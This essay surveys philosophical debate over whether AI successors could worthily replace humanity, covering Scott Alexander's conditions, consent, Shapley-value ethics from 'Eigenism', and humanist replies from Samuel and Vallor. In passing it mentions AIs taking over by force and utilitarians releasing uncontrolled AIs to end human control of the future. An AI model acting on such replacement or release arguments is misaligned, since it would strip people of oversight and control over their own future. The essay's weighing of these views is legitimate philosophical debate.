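In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says he is willing to be replaced by the right AIs but doubts that we will get them by default. He says he would be more comfortable with being replaced if the AIs were conscious, lived as separate individuals, cared about art and philosophy, and didn't take over by force.

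He hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious. But consciousness might arise from only a few ways of processing information, and in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, which today's AIs don't have. Barnett would reply that AIs could also be more conscious than we are. Nobody can rule that out, but it would be strange to risk humanity's survival on that possibility.

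Alexander is more hopeful about individuality, because companies already run millions of copies of the same model, though he isn't sure whether a large group of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. As for curiosity, almost any AI would study physics, since physics helps with nearly every goal. But music may be an accidental product of how human brains work, or a way for people to show off to one another, and an AI that engineers ruthlessly optimised for one task might have nothing like it.

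Some people hope to avoid the problem by merging with AI. Alexander points out that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. He also cites chess, where a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program playing alone for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but now adds nothing. He expects that by the time anyone can merge a person with an AI, the person will only slow the AI down.

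His conditions are stricter than Faggella's in one important way, because even a conscious and creative AI would fail them if it seized power. He also thinks making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust to decide humanity's fate. If he is right, people who want a worthy successor and people who want AI to stay under control need to do the same work first, and can postpone their disagreement until they have done it.

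### Whose consent?

Alexander's condition about force is easy to agree with. *Unpicking Extinction* argues that if one group wiped out the rest of us, the survivors would be our murderers, and it's hard to think of a murderer as a worthy successor. The essay objects much less to humans gradually changing into something else, as they already change their bodies with transplants and contraceptives.

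However, AIs could replace people without either murdering them or getting their consent. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future shared by humans and AIs, warns that this could happen through the kind of slow economic decline that Dean Ball describes. It also warns that utilitarians who think AIs matter morally might release uncontrolled AIs to stop humans from keeping permanent control of the future.

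The less people can recover from a change, the more their agreement to it should matter. A supporter of replacement could object that people always make large changes without everyone's consent, as they did with the steam engine. But a weaver who lost his job to a machine could find other work, and his children could benefit from cheap cloth. People couldn't recover from extinction, and there would be no later human generations to benefit.

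Future artificial creatures can't consent to being created. Shiller thinks this doesn't matter if their lives would be good, and most parents would agree, since no child consents to being born. But parents have some idea of what their child's life will be like, and this is harder to predict for an artificial creature.

### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel objects to weighing humans against AIs at all. In her Vox report, she writes that value is "always value to someone", and that "we're valuable to us". She grew up with a Jewish teaching that people should keep a note in each pocket, one to remind them that they are only dust and the other to remind them that the world was made for them. She thinks people who accept replacement have forgotten the second note.

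This is a good answer to anyone who claims to judge from the universe's point of view, and it resembles Bernard Williams's defence of human prejudice. It is a less complete answer to Shiller, because if his artificial creatures were conscious, their lives would be valuable to them, and he can say so without taking the universe's point of view.

Samuel could reply that the artificial beings don't exist yet, and that nobody misses out if people never create them. Many people find this natural. They think it's wrong to have a child who will be in agony, but not wrong to decide against having a happy one. Shiller rejects that difference. He argues that if harms to future people count, benefits must count too, or people couldn't adopt any policy with mixed effects. But we could avoid this problem by counting both the good and the bad effects on people who will exist in any case, while still denying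 that we have a reason to create extra people so that they can be happy.

*Eigenism* answers Shiller differently. It argues that AI lives can matter, but that their value depends on how they are connected to lives that already exist. It uses the Shapley value, a mathematical way to divide credit among the members of a group according to what each adds. If a band has one drummer and four identical guitarists, the drummer gets a lot of credit and the guitarists share theirs. In the same way, a trillion copies of one mildly happy AI would share the credit for what they have in common, so making more of them would add very little.

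This would block the least attractive kind of replacement, in which vast numbers of barely happy AIs outweigh a smaller population with wonderful lives. Parfit called a similar result the "Repugnant Conclusion". But it's uncomfortable to make anyone's moral weight depend on what they bring to a community, since a lonely man with no unusual talents feels toothache as badly as anyone else. Shiller could also design his creatures to be varied and deeply attached to humans, and *Eigenism* would then give less reason to object to them.

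### What humanists think people should become

Humanists who reject replacement disagree about how far people should change themselves. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter on Catholic teaching, refers to a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human". Samuel cites this as an example of the view that technology is welcome for curing disease but not for augmenting the species. People who hold this view would approve of a brain implant that lets a paralysed woman move her arm, but not one that gives a healthy woman a sixth sense.

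Samuel thinks this isn't enough. Humans have never been a fixed category. Farming, for example, changed our diet so much that it reshaped our jaws. She expects people to look very different in a million years, and wants a new humanism to help people decide which changes to accept. So she could approve of some enhancements that Leo, on her reading, would refuse, and a cautious transhumanist might agree with her about particular implants. But she rejects the idea that enhancement should end with something better replacing us.

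Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, also rejects the search for fixed traits that make humans special, calling it "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror*, she borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have to make themselves by choosing what to become. On this view, changing ourselves is part of being human, and handing the choice to a machine would give up something important.

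Vallor distrusts people's reasons for wanting to leave humanity behind. In an interview republished as *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she says that people have lost faith in one another because they are tired, lonely and uncertain about the future. She thinks anti-humanism is a symptom of this, and that its supporters present it as enlightenment. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't make their arguments invalid. In her Noema essay, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor answers one of those arguments more directly. She objects that talk of "superhuman" AI leaves out what is most important about being human. An AI could beat people at every task an employer would pay for without being a better friend or person.

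Shiller would agree, since his creatures would have to be loving and wise as well as clever. He and the humanists disagree about what follows if somebody makes them.

### Facts and values

Some of these disputes could in principle be settled by evidence. Others would remain even if everyone knew exactly what was going to happen.

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Would AI successors be conscious? | Fact, though nobody has a reliable test |
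| Would their lives be good? | Both, since people also disagree about what makes a life good |
| Is there room for humans and AIs to flourish together? | Fact |
| Would a delay make AI safer, and how many people would die waiting for new medicines? | Fact |
| Do we have a reason to create happy beings who wouldn't otherwise exist? | Value |
| May people prefer their own kind? | Value |
| Could a large enough gain justify killing people or ignoring their wishes? | Value |
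| How much certainty does an irreversible choice need? | Value, once the probabilities are known |

If scientists proved that AIs would never feel anything, Shiller's argument would fail, and he and Samuel could both support keeping humans. But Samuel could accept proof that AIs would be conscious, kind and much happier than we are, and still want her own species to continue. Shiller would ask her to have "the grace to step out of the way", and further experiments couldn't settle whether she should.
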